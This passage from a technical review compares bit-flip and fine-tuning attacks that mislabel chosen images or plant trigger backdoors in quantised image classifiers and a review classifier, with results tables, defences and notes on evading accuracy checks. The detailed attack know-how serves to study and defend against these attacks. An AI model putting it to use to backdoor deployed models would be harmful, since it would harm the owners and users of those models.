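| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 1,729,685 | 4,115 | 364 | 1,030 | 197 | 69.89 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 1,900,752 | 3,231 | 350 | 441 | 107 | 69.72 |

On the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet, fine-tuning and TA-LBF both achieved 100% success, but fine-tuning flipped about 37,600 times as many bits, about 7% of the weight bits in the last layer. An attacker could not realistically flip that many chosen bits in a running machine's memory.

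TA-LBF's flip counts are probably close to the limits that Bai and colleagues set, so fewer flips might sometimes be enough. Their procedure starts with a limit of 5 flips, or 50 for VGG on ImageNet, and doubles it when the attack fails. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet, the attack averaged 5.57 flips with a standard deviation of 1.58, almost exactly as if 89% of the images took 5 flips and the other 11% took 10.

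The starting limit also affects comparisons between networks. Bai and colleagues observe that every attack needs more flips on the ImageNet VGG than on the ResNet, and suggest VGG's greater width as one reason. The difference is real, since the other attacks show it too, but TA-LBF's starting limit was ten times as high on VGG, so nothing pushed it towards a solution with 20 flips. Later, *One-bit Flip is All You Need* reduced the average to about one flip, but its attacker also trains the network before releasing it.

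### Accuracy after the attack

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Fine-tuning | TBT | T-BFA | Fault sneaking | Gradient descent | TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 92.16 | 85.01 | 88.07 | 87.56 | 88.38 | 86.73 | 88.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 91.90 | 84.37 | 87.79 | 86.46 | 87.73 | 86.25 | 87.82 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 93.20 | 84.31 | 77.79 | 89.83 | 88.80 | 85.51 | 86.06 |
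| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 92.61 | 83.31 | 83.90 | 88.74 | 87.58 | 85.08 | 85.91 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 69.50 | 59.33 | 69.18 | 68.71 | 69.27 | 69.26 | 69.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 66.77 | 15.65 | 66.36 | 65.86 | 66.44 | 66.54 | 66.69 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 73.31 | 62.08 | 72.99 | 73.09 | 73.28 | 73.29 | 73.28 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 71.76 | 17.76 | 71.18 | 71.49 | 71.69 | 71.73 | 71.73 |

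On CIFAR-10, accuracy after fine-tuning was only 1.75 to 3.45 points lower than after TA-LBF, and both attacks did noticeable damage. On the 8-bit VGG, for example, TA-LBF lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and fine-tuning by 8.9. Accuracy varies by about 3 points between individual attacks, so the results of many single runs would overlap, but an average over 1,000 attacks is accurate to about a tenth of a point.

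The gap is much larger on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 10 to 11 points on 8-bit models and by more than 50 points on 4-bit models, while TA-LBF never lowered it by more than 0.09 points.

The margin $\delta$ may explain why even TA-LBF does noticeable harm on CIFAR-10. The margin there is 10, so the loss penalises the attack until the target's logit is 20 above the true class's. On ImageNet the margin is 3, and rises to 10 only if the attack fails. A larger margin requires a bigger change, which affects other images more. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, so the two whose weights change account for a fifth of the test images, compared with one in 500 on ImageNet.

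Flipping fewer bits did not reliably preserve more accuracy. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 VGG, the fault sneaking attack flipped 34 times as many bits as TA-LBF but kept accuracy 2.7 percentage points higher. Bai and colleagues also drew the decision boundaries of a small network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. The gradient descent attack shifted the boundaries drastically, while the fault sneaking attack left them about as intact as TA-LBF did, despite flipping ten times as many bits as either of the other two attacks.

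### Networks trained to resist bit flips

Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 8-bit ResNets with two defences from the work on untargeted bit-flip attacks. One, piece-wise clustering, comes from *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (2020). It adds a penalty during training that removes weights close to zero, and a coefficient sets the penalty's strength. The other defence widens every layer of the network.

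The table compares fine-tuning with the gradient descent attack (GDA) and TA-LBF.

| 8-bit ResNet | Original accuracy | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Accuracy: GDA | Accuracy: TA-LBF | Flips: fine-tuning | Flips: GDA | Flips: TA-LBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 92.16 | 85.01 | 86.73 | 88.20 | 1,508 | 26.83 | 5.57 |
| Clustering, 0.0005 | 91.42 | 84.28 | 85.28 | 87.92 | 1,868 | 41.33 | 13.47 |
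| Clustering, 0.001 | 91.01 | 84.06 | 84.12 | 87.30 | 1,894 | 52.76 | 18.93 |
| Clustering, 0.005 | 88.03 | 81.08 | 79.23 | 83.63 | 1,775 | 64.87 | 25.52 |
| Clustering, 0.01 | 85.65 | 78.73 | 75.33 | 80.51 | 1,749 | 59.17 | 24.60 |
| Double width | 94.29 | 86.46 | 89.83 | 90.96 | 2,753 | 48.96 | 8.79 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 69.50 | 59.33 | 69.26 | 69.41 | 277,424 | 18.54 | 7.37 |
| Clustering, 0.001 | 63.62 | 43.44 | 63.14 | 63.52 | 762,268 | 107.59 | 51.11 |
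| Double width | 71.35 | 63.51 | 71.30 | 71.30 | 507,457 | 20.01 | 8.48 |

TA-LBF kept its 100% success rate against both defences. Clustering did weaken fine-tuning on ImageNet. The attack's success rate fell to 92.2%, it flipped nearly three times as many bits, and it lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points instead of 10. But clustering itself lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 5.9 points before any attack, far more than TA-LBF does.

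TA-LBF's rise from 7 to 51 flips on the clustered ImageNet network is weak evidence that the defence works, because Bai and colleagues raised the starting limit from 5 to 50 for that test. The gradient descent attack, which has no such limit, needed almost six times as many flips with clustering. This is better evidence that clustering makes attacks harder.

Doubling the width had less effect on the constrained attacks. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues also tried networks three and four times as wide. TA-LBF needed 12.29 and 8.37 flips on these, while fine-tuning's count rose to about 4,000 and 4,500. The standard ResNet-20 has 64 features in its last layer, so fine-tuning flipped between a fifth and a third of the layer's weight bits at every width. Its flip count grows roughly with the size of the layer, while TA-LBF's depends mainly on the image being attacked.

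### Whether missing data explain the lost accuracy

Bai and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's poor accuracy to the absence of the training data, but that can't be the whole cause. No attack in the comparison had the training data, and the gradient descent attack, which didn't even have auxiliary images, still kept more accuracy than fine-tuning in all eight undefended settings. On the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet, it kept 69.26%, against 59.33% for fine-tuning with 512 clean images.

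The fault sneaking attack is an even closer comparison, because it had as many auxiliary images as fine-tuning. It also uses gradient steps, and it becomes fine-tuning if the term that favours changing fewer parameters is removed. With that term, it left accuracy at 69.27% on the same network, and at 66.44% at 4 bits, compared with 15.65% for fine-tuning at 4 bits. Most of fine-tuning's accuracy loss on ImageNet was therefore avoidable without more data. The two runs also use different loss functions on the clean images and possibly handle rounding differently, so the term may not account for all of the improvement.

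Clean images do matter in other cases. On the CIFAR-10 networks with the strongest clustering, fine-tuning kept 3.4 points more accuracy than the gradient descent attack, although it flipped 30 times as many bits. These networks need larger changes before they mislabel an image, and clean images are probably more useful when changes are larger because they show what the changes damage.

*T-BFA* reports similar results. It used one search method on an 8-bit ImageNet ResNet-18 to make the network classify all photographs of hens as "goose". Without images from other classes in the loss, accuracy fell from 69.23% to about 32%. With 25 such images, it fell only to about 59%, even though the attack flipped more bits (27 on average instead of 17). Changing the label of a whole class requires a much broader change to the network than changing the label of one photograph, so there is more damage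 for the images from other classes to prevent.

TA-LBF with auxiliary images had a modest advantage over the gradient descent attack, of 0.6 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.15 on ImageNet. Bai and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary images for TA-LBF from 25 to 800 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy improved markedly up to about 200 images.

### What fine-tuning was free to change

The 2021 paper says only that fine-tuning changed the last layer. In their 2022 extension, Bai and colleagues add that fine-tuning used the same objective as TA-LBF without the constraints. But fine-tuning must also have changed the weights of many more classes than TA-LBF did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints.

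Each class in ResNet-18's last layer has 512 weights, so at 8 bits the two classes that TA-LBF may alter have 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits in total. Fine-tuning flipped 277,424 bits on average. Even if it flipped every bit of each class it changed, it must have changed at least 68 classes, and it probably changed most of the 1,000. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning an 8-bit ResNet-20 also flipped more bits than two classes contain, 1,508 compared with 1,024.

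This freedom could explain how clean images made fine-tuning worse. The loss on the auxiliary images is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. A gradient step on it changes the weights of class $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta \sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = j] - p_j(x_i)\big)\, g(x_i),$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the feature list of auxiliary image $i$, $p_j(x_i)$ is the probability the network gives class $j$ on that image, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i=j]$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise. If no auxiliary image belongs to class $j$, the indicator is always 0. The features in these networks are never negative, so every term then pushes the class's weights down, and its logit falls on all images, including those it should win.

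With 512 auxiliary images and 1,000 classes, at least 488 ImageNet classes have no image. On CIFAR-10, 128 images can cover all ten classes many times over, which fits the much smaller losses there. The constrained attacks avoid the problem in different ways: TA-LBF freezes 998 of the 1,000 classes, the gradient descent attack has no auxiliary loss, and the fault sneaking attack's penalty on a clean image is zero as long as the model classifies it correctly. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, their own account is partly right, since more data would help fine-tuning by providing examples of classes that it otherwise changes without any.

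The collapse at 4 bits needs a further explanation. Fine-tuning flipped nearly the same share of the ResNet's last-layer bits at both precisions, 6.8% at 8 bits and 6.6% at 4, yet accuracy fell by 10 points at 8 bits and 51 at 4. The likely reason is that quantisation steps are larger at 4 bits. In the scheme that *T-BFA* describes, the step is the layer's largest weight divided by 127 at 8 bits and by 7 at 4 bits, which makes the 4-bit step about 18 times as large. A weight that changes by just over half a step is rounded to a full step, so many small changes that would do little harm at 8 bits are either rounded away at 4 bits or become large.

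Bai and colleagues' best evidence for limiting the number of changes comes from TA-LBF itself. They kept its success rate at 100% on the 8-bit ResNets and varied the starting values of $k$ and $\lambda$. Accuracy rose as they allowed more flips, then fell beyond a certain number. All these runs changed the same two classes and had auxiliary images, so neither the frozen classes nor missing data can explain the decline. However, $\lambda$ also changed, so the number of flips may not be the only cause.

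### Tuning and running time

TA-LBF also had the advantage of searching for its settings separately for each image. The search starts with a large $\lambda$ (100 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet), which gives priority to the auxiliary images. It halves $\lambda$ each time the attack fails. After eight failures it doubles $k$ and starts again, for up to four values of $k$. Each image therefore gets roughly the smallest flip limit and the strongest protection of accuracy that still produce the wrong label.

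Neither paper describes such a search for fine-tuning or gives its $\lambda$, step size or stopping rule. Fine-tuning succeeded on every ImageNet image in the undefended networks, so there was room to try a larger $\lambda$ or an earlier stop, which might have saved some accuracy.

Fine-tuning wasn't especially quick either. Bai and colleagues timed ten attacks per method on the 8-bit ResNets:

| Seconds per image | Fine-tuning | TBT | T-BFA | Fault sneaking | Gradient descent | TA-LBF |
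|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 389 | 35.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 113 |
| ImageNet | 124 | 31,426 | 19.2 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 223 |

TA-LBF took seven times as long as fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and almost twice as long on ImageNet, but a difference of a few minutes hardly matters to someone preparing an attack on one chosen image. The gradient descent attack was faster than fine-tuning on both datasets and also did better on flips and accuracy, so speed isn't a reason to prefer fine-tuning.

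### How far the verdict holds

Bai and colleagues call fine-tuning infeasible in their discussion of the CIFAR-10 results, where its accuracy is closest to that of the other attacks. The flip count there supports this, since even fine-tuning's lowest average, 392 flips, is about 75 times what TA-LBF needed. For an attacker who flips bits in memory, different training data would make fine-tuning feasible only if it also made fine-tuning alter far fewer weights.

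If an attacker replaces the model file, how easily the recipient could detect the attack by checking accuracy depends on the network. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet, accuracy falls from 92% to 85% after fine-tuning and to 88% after TA-LBF, and a careful recipient might reject both. On ImageNet, fine-tuning lowers the 8-bit network's accuracy by 10 points, which is easy to notice, and leaves the 4-bit network nearly useless.

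The experiments do not show whether fine-tuning would still fail for this attacker under better conditions. No run used the full training data, restricted fine-tuning to the two classes that TA-LBF changes, or searched for the best settings for each image. An attacker who can replace the file also doesn't need to limit the changes to seven bit flips. On the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet, the fault sneaking attack flipped 441 bits and lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, which would be good enough if the file were tested only for accuracy.

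## Fine-tuning against bit-level search for planting a trigger (2022)

Planting a backdoor is a broader task than changing the label of one image, because every input that carries the trigger has to go to the target class, including inputs the attacker has never seen. In the second experiment of their 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues compared fine-tuning with two other methods, TBT and their own new attack, TSA ("triggered samples attack"). Fine-tuning never matched TSA on both success and accuracy, but how it fell short varied by network. Sometimes it flipped few bits, sometimes it kept nearly all the accuracy, and on one network the trigger had no effect.

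### Optimising the trigger and the weights together

The trigger is a square patch in the bottom right corner of the image, 10 × 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 40 × 40 on ImageNet. The attacker chooses the patch's pixels, $q$, as well as the new bits $\hat{b}$. TSA solves

$$\min_{\hat{b},\,q} \; \mu \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i^q; \hat{b}),\, t\big) + \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i; \hat{b}),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{b} \in \{0,1\}^n, \;\; d_H(b,\hat{b}) \le k.$$

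Here $x_i$ is an auxiliary image with the correct label $y_i$, $x_i^q$ is the same image with the patch over its corner, $t$ is the target class and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. The first sum falls as more patched images are classified as $t$, the second penalises errors on clean images, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. Since patched images can come from any class, the attack may change the last-layer weights of every class, not just two.

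Like the single-image attack, TSA lets the bits vary continuously and gradually forces them back to 0 or 1. It also takes a gradient step on the patch with each update of the bits, so the patch ends up suited to the weights that the attacker will store.

A large enough patch makes the weight change almost unnecessary. Bai and colleagues varied its size on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet:

| Patch size | Share of the image | Post-attack accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Bits flipped |
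|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4% | 51.84 | 95.02 | 14.9 |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 75.40 | 95.18 | 9.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 10% | 88.82 | 95.67 | 4.3 |
| 12 × 12 | 14% | 91.43 | 98.61 | 1.5 |
| 14 × 14 | 19% | 92.00 | 99.82 | 0.4 |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 92.15 | 99.99 | 0.1 |

These figures are averages over ten target classes, so 0.1 flips means that nine of the ten networks were unchanged. At that patch size, TSA is effectively an adversarial attack. The success rate of a trigger attack depends on both the patch and the weight change, so a low bit-flip count may reflect a powerful patch.

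Joint optimisation also works with less visible triggers. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the patch with faint noise and slight shifts in pixel positions, and reached 95% success on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with ten bit flips.

### How TBT picks its bits

TBT settles the trigger before it changes any weights. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, describe three steps:

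1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights on some sample images. Keep the weights of the target class with the largest gradients, typically about 150. Each of them multiplies one feature.
2. Leave the network alone and adjust the patch until it drives those features to a high value, which Rakin and colleagues set at 10.
3. Retrain only the selected weights by gradient descent, using clean images with their correct labels and patched images with the target label. The bits that differ afterwards are the ones to flip.

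The second step reduces spill-over. Suppose the patch raises 20 features to a value of 10 each, and they average 1 on ordinary images. Increasing the target class's weight on each feature by 0.1 adds 20 × 10 × 0.1 = 20 to the target's logit when the patch is present, but only 20 × 1 × 0.1 = 2 when it is absent.

The third step is fine-tuning with a limit on which weights may change. TBT doesn't limit the bits directly, so its bit-flip count mostly follows the number of weights selected. On an 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Rakin and colleagues changed 24 weights with 84 flips and 145 weights with 623. The 84-flip attack succeeded 92% of the time but reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 82.3%. Changing 97 weights with 413 flips kept accuracy at 89.1%. A larger patch improved accuracy further but still needed around 630 flips, because TBT retrained nearly the same number of weights.

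TBT also does not account for which bits can flip in a particular memory chip, so *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a purely algorithmic attack.

The comparison therefore includes two kinds of fine-tuning. The method that Bai and colleagues call fine-tuning changes the whole last layer and the patch, using TSA's objective without its constraints. TBT fine-tunes a preselected part of one class's weights. All three attacks used the same patch size, and each had as many auxiliary images as in the single-image experiment.

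### Results on undefended networks

| | Success (%): fine-tuning | Success (%): TBT | Success (%): TSA | Flips: fine-tuning | Flips: TBT | Flips: TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 84.25 | 85.60 | 96.06 | 18.9 | 63.7 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 79.73 | 86.99 | 96.48 | 18.5 | 27.6 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 97.97 | 47.65 | 95.59 | 2,131 | 603 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 95.96 | 61.72 | 94.22 | 2,271 | 266 | 5.4 |
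| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 73.38 | 94.99 | 95.63 | 962 | 605 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 0.05 | 95.42 | 99.98 | 706 | 268 | 11.2 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 84.09 | 97.48 | 99.85 | 9,846 | 4,631 | 165 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 43.28 | 75.95 | 99.99 | 14,320 | 4,359 | 224 |

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Fine-tuning | TBT | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8-bit | 92.16 | 84.23 | 87.52 | 88.09 |
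| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 4-bit | 91.90 | 82.38 | 86.23 | 87.69 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 8-bit | 93.20 | 19.77 | 78.30 | 92.04 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 4-bit | 92.61 | 30.75 | 83.87 | 89.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 8-bit | 69.50 | 69.24 | 65.99 | 69.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet, 4-bit | 66.77 | 66.50 | 63.35 | 64.88 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 8-bit | 73.31 | 71.20 | 73.01 | 72.89 |
| ImageNet, VGG, 4-bit | 71.76 | 68.90 | 71.30 | 69.04 |

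Each figure is an average over only ten changed networks on CIFAR-10 or five on ImageNet, one per target class, and results vary widely between classes. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet, success rates have a standard deviation of 14 points for fine-tuning and 18 for TBT, so the gap of about one point between their averages is too small to be meaningful. TBT's 75.95% average on the 4-bit ImageNet VGG has a standard deviation of 42 points, which is consistent with one target class failing almost completely and the other four reaching about 95%. TSA's success rate varies less than theirs, but its accuracy is no steadier. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet, accuracy after the attack was 92.01% when the target was class 2 (birds) and 78.30% when it was class 5 (dogs).

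The trigger-planting results contradict all three generalisations about fine-tuning suggested by the single-image results: that it nearly always succeeds, flips the most bits and usually reduces accuracy the most.

Fine-tuning exceeded 95% success only on the two VGG models trained on CIFAR-10. On the 4-bit ResNet trained on ImageNet, its success rate was 0.05%, no better than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

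Fine-tuning flipped fewer bits than TBT on both CIFAR-10 ResNets. It also flipped far fewer than it had on the same networks in the single-image experiment, with 18.9 instead of 1,508 on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 ResNet and 962 instead of 277,424 on the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet. The number of flips therefore depends on the task, on how long and how hard the attacker trains, and here on how much the patch contributes to the attack. Fine-tuning still flipped at least four times as many bits as TSA, the constrained search, on every undefended network.

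Fine-tuning's accuracy loss ranges from about a quarter of a point on the two ImageNet ResNets to 73 points on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 VGG. On the 4-bit ResNet, fine-tuning kept more accuracy than the other two attacks, but its trigger didn't work.

TSA is clearly better on the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet, but Bai and colleagues' earlier word "infeasible" doesn't fit the fine-tuning result for an attacker who can replace the model file. That attacker doesn't need to care about 962 flips, a loss of 0.26 points would hardly show up in an accuracy check, and the trigger works on almost three images in four.

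### When the network always answers with the target class

A network that gives the target class for every image has a perfect success rate, but its accuracy is only 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 VGG came close to this, with 97.97% success and 19.77% accuracy. The networks with defences include an even clearer case:

| 8-bit ResNet | Original accuracy | Accuracy: fine-tuning | Accuracy: TBT | Accuracy: TSA | Success: fine-tuning | Success: TBT | Success: TSA |
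|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clustering | 91.01 | 90.06 | 88.97 | 87.46 | 39.78 | 41.27 | 92.08 |
| CIFAR-10, double width | 94.29 | 69.17 | 90.22 | 90.22 | 35.46 | 62.17 | 95.24 |
| ImageNet, clustering | 63.62 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 56.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.94 |
| ImageNet, double width | 71.35 | 6.19 | 66.54 | 70.97 | 97.53 | 92.16 | 97.96 |

Piece-wise clustering changes the weight distribution from one peak to two, as *ZeBRA* (2021) describes. On the clustered ImageNet network, both fine-tuning and TBT reduced accuracy to exactly 0.10% for all five target classes. Bai and colleagues say that the attacks turned the network into a "random output generator" and count this in the defence's favour. But all the patched images went to the target class, whereas random outputs would send only about one in a thousand there. The figures fit a network that gives the target class for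 every image, with or without the trigger. Such a network has no backdoor, because the trigger makes no difference.

This is also a doubtful success for the defence. Fine-tuning flipped 1,048 bits on the clustered network, only 9% more than on the undefended one, and destroyed its accuracy. An owner would notice the damage at once, so a stealthy attack would fail, but an attacker who only wanted to disable the network would succeed.

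TSA kept its high success rate, but its accuracy loss on this network was 6.8 points instead of 0.05. It needed 63.6 flips, more than the limit of 50 that the paper gives for ImageNet ResNets, so either Bai and colleagues raised the limit for this test or the search exceeded it.

On CIFAR-10 with clustering, fine-tuning took 14.2 bit flips and lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the trigger worked on only 40% of images.

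### Possible causes

Bai and colleagues don't investigate why fine-tuning behaves so differently across networks, and they again don't report the fine-tuning settings, so the explanations below are inferences from the figures.

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning balanced the two losses poorly. For TSA, Bai and colleagues tuned $\mu$ for each network, settling on 100 on CIFAR-10, 20,000 on the ImageNet ResNet and 30,000 on the ImageNet VGG. They found on CIFAR-10 that a larger $\mu$ raises TSA's success rate but lowers accuracy and requires more flips. A value that was too small for the ImageNet ResNet and too large for the CIFAR-10 VGG would explain why fine-tuning left the first with intact accuracy but a weak trigger, and made the second give nearly every input the same answer. Copying TSA's values might not help, because TSA's limits restrain the weights when $\mu$ is large,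 and fine-tuning has no such restraint.

The balance set by $\mu$ can't easily explain the result on the double-width CIFAR-10 ResNet, though, where fine-tuning lost 25 points of accuracy and flipped 936 bits but reached only 35% success. Changing $\mu$ should trade success for accuracy, but this run did badly on both. The optimisation itself may have gone wrong, for example because the steps were too large.

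Rounding is another possible explanation, especially for the 0.05%. Fine-tuning may have fitted the patch to unrounded weights, in which case the patch would no longer match the network once the weights were rounded. The mismatch should be worse at 4 bits, where the rounding steps are larger, and fine-tuning's success on ImageNet does fall there, from 73% to almost zero on ResNet and from 84% to 43% on VGG. TBT is less exposed to this problem because its patch acts on features from the earlier layers, which the attack doesn't change. It reached 95% on the same 4-bit ResNet. TSA avoids the problem by adjusting the patch while it forces the bits to 0 or 1.

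Rounding can't simply have erased the attack, however, because fine-tuning still changed 706 bits in the 4-bit ImageNet ResNet. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it flipped almost the same number of bits at both precisions, with similar success. If rounding had removed most small updates, the lower-precision network should have had far fewer flips.

Fine-tuning and TSA had the same number of clean images, so a shortage of images can't explain the difference between their results. Extra images helped TSA differently from how they helped the single-image attack. When Bai and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 400 on CIFAR-10, TSA's success rate rose until about 200 images, while accuracy hardly changed. The extra images probably helped the patch work on images outside the attacker's set.

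The limit on flips doesn't fully explain TSA's low counts either, because TSA could flip 50 bits on the undefended ImageNet ResNets but used only 3.4 and 11.2. Fitting the patch to weights that the network can store may matter more, and fine-tuning could do that too. An attacker could round the fine-tuned weights, freeze them and optimise the patch again without flipping more bits. Bai and colleagues don't report trying this.

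## Fine-tuning with a limit on how far or how many weights move

In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, fine-tuning differed from the constrained attacks in several ways at once, so its failures could come from gradient training itself or from the missing limit. Three other studies help separate these explanations by planting backdoors through fine-tuning with and without a limit or penalty. Their results suggest that gradient training is not the cause, because with the full training data, fine-tuning without any limit plants a working backdoor and lowers accuracy by less than two points. Limits help most when clean data are scarce, or when the attacker wants individual answers to stay the same. None of the three studies counts bit flips.

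### A limit on how far each weight moves

In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues start from a trained network with weights $\theta$ and look for new weights $\theta'$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \sum_x \Big[\ell\big(f(x+T;\theta'),\, t\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(f(x;\theta'),\, f(x;\theta)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

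Here $x+T$ is an input with the trigger added, $t$ is the target class and $\ell$ is cross-entropy. The second term trains the new network to give the same answers as the original network on clean inputs. The limit applies to the largest change to any single weight, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the weight change. The permitted weights form a norm ball, which for this norm is a box centred on the original weights.

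After each gradient step, projection returns any weight that has left the box to the nearest edge. Suppose a weight started at 0.30 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. If a step takes it to 0.325, projection sets it to 0.31, but would leave a value of 0.305 unchanged. Every weight may still change, so this limit is little help to an attacker who has to flip bits in memory. ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, and raising each by one 8-bit step would take about half a million flips.

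The attacker holds the whole training set and adds a triggered copy of every example. The baseline uses the same loss and data with no limit, so only $\epsilon$ differs. On CIFAR-10 the trigger is a black 5 × 5 patch in the corner, and the target class is "dog":

| Largest change allowed ($\epsilon$) | ResNet-20: accuracy (%) | ResNet-20: success (%) | ResNet-32: accuracy (%) | ResNet-32: success (%) | ResNet-56: accuracy (%) | ResNet-56: success (%) |
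|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.48 | – | 92.34 | – | 93.27 | – |
| 0.002 | 86.82 | 18.11 | 88.25 | 36.78 | 89.34 | 75.39 |
| 0.005 | 87.27 | 90.62 | 90.43 | 99.42 | 91.95 | 99.92 |
| 0.01 | 89.76 | 99.78 | 91.48 | 99.96 | 92.23 | 99.99 |
| 0.02 | 90.03 | 99.95 | 91.52 | 99.95 | 92.52 | 99.98 |
| No limit | 90.21 | 99.98 | 91.82 | 99.99 | 92.89 | 99.99 |

Fine-tuning without a limit preserved the most accuracy on all three networks, and none of the limited versions had a higher success rate. The tightest limit did badly on both measures. On ResNet-20, it reduced the success rate to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and accuracy still fell by 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 without a limit. Results were better on deeper networks, probably because they have more weights that can each contribute a small change.

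A similar pattern appears in a text classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, where the backdoor is triggered by putting the word "trigger" at the start of a review. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack had almost no effect. At 0.005, its success rate rose to 72%, but accuracy fell from 79.96% to 72.76%. At 0.1, the success rate reached 100% and accuracy recovered to 78.87%. Garg and colleagues suggest that when the weights can move only slightly, training settles on values that favour the backdoor, and that when they can move further, it can achieve both the backdoor and good accuracy.

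The limit does make the changes smaller. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the largest weight change in ResNet-20 was about a fifth of what it was without a limit. But unlimited fine-tuning did not make large changes to that network either, moving no weight by more than about 0.05.

Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning did much worse on an 8-bit ResNet-20, with 84% success and an eight-point drop in accuracy. It used 128 clean images instead of the full training set, changed only the last layer, and its changes had to still work after the weights were rounded. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but the absence of a limit can't, because neither run had one.

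### Equal accuracy with different answers

Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on individual inputs. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 images correctly. If their ten mistakes fall on different images, one network is right and the other wrong on 20 images, although their accuracy is identical. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, call changes of this kind instance-wise side effects. They measure them with a consistency score, the correlation between the network's results before and after tuning:

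$$C = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(s'_i - \bar{s}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s'_i - \bar{s}')^2}}.$$

For a classifier, $s_i$ is 1 if the original network labels input $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. $s'_i$ is defined the same way for the changed network, and the bars mark averages. In the example, the score is 1 if the two networks make the same ten mistakes, 0.44 if they share five, and −0.11 if they share none.

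On CIFAR-10, unlimited fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 93.87% to 92.72%, with a consistency of 0.572. These figures imply that about 330 of the 10,000 test images went from right to wrong and about 210 from wrong to right. An accuracy check shows only the net loss of 115. The individual changes matter most to an attacker who replaces a model file already in use, because users may notice different answers to familiar inputs.

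### A limit on how many weights change

Zhang and colleagues expect fewer side effects if fewer weights change. Their most direct method adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss $L$:

$$\min_{w} \; L(w) + \lambda \lVert w - w_0 \rVert_1,$$

where $w_0$ is the original weights and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. It stands in for the number of changed weights, which gradient descent can't minimise. After each step, soft thresholding shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. If the amount is 0.01, a change of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and a change of 0.008 disappears. Useful changes shrink too, whereas the fault sneaking attack's threshold leaves the surviving changes at full size.

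Their other methods fix the number of weights, $n$, and choose which ones to train. A selecting method picks them in advance, either at random or using a gradient or a trial run. In the best version, the attacker fine-tunes every weight, estimates how much each one contributed to the fall in the loss, then returns to the original network and trains only the $n$ largest contributors. A dynamic method starts by training all the weights, and at intervals resets and freezes those that have changed least, until $n$ remain. This resembles the compression step of the 2017 gradient descent attack, except that training continues between rounds, so the remaining weights can compensate for those just reset.

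Every method in the backdoor tests had the whole training set, with the trigger added to half the inputs. The baseline was the same training applied to all the weights. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a five-pixel trigger:

| Method | Weights changed | Accuracy (%) | Success (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 93.87 | – | – |
| Unlimited fine-tuning | 11 million | 92.72 | 98.56 | 0.572 |
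| $\ell_1$ penalty | 303 | 92.06 | 93.24 | 0.712 |
| Random selection | 10,000 | 91.01 | 95.96 | 0.641 |
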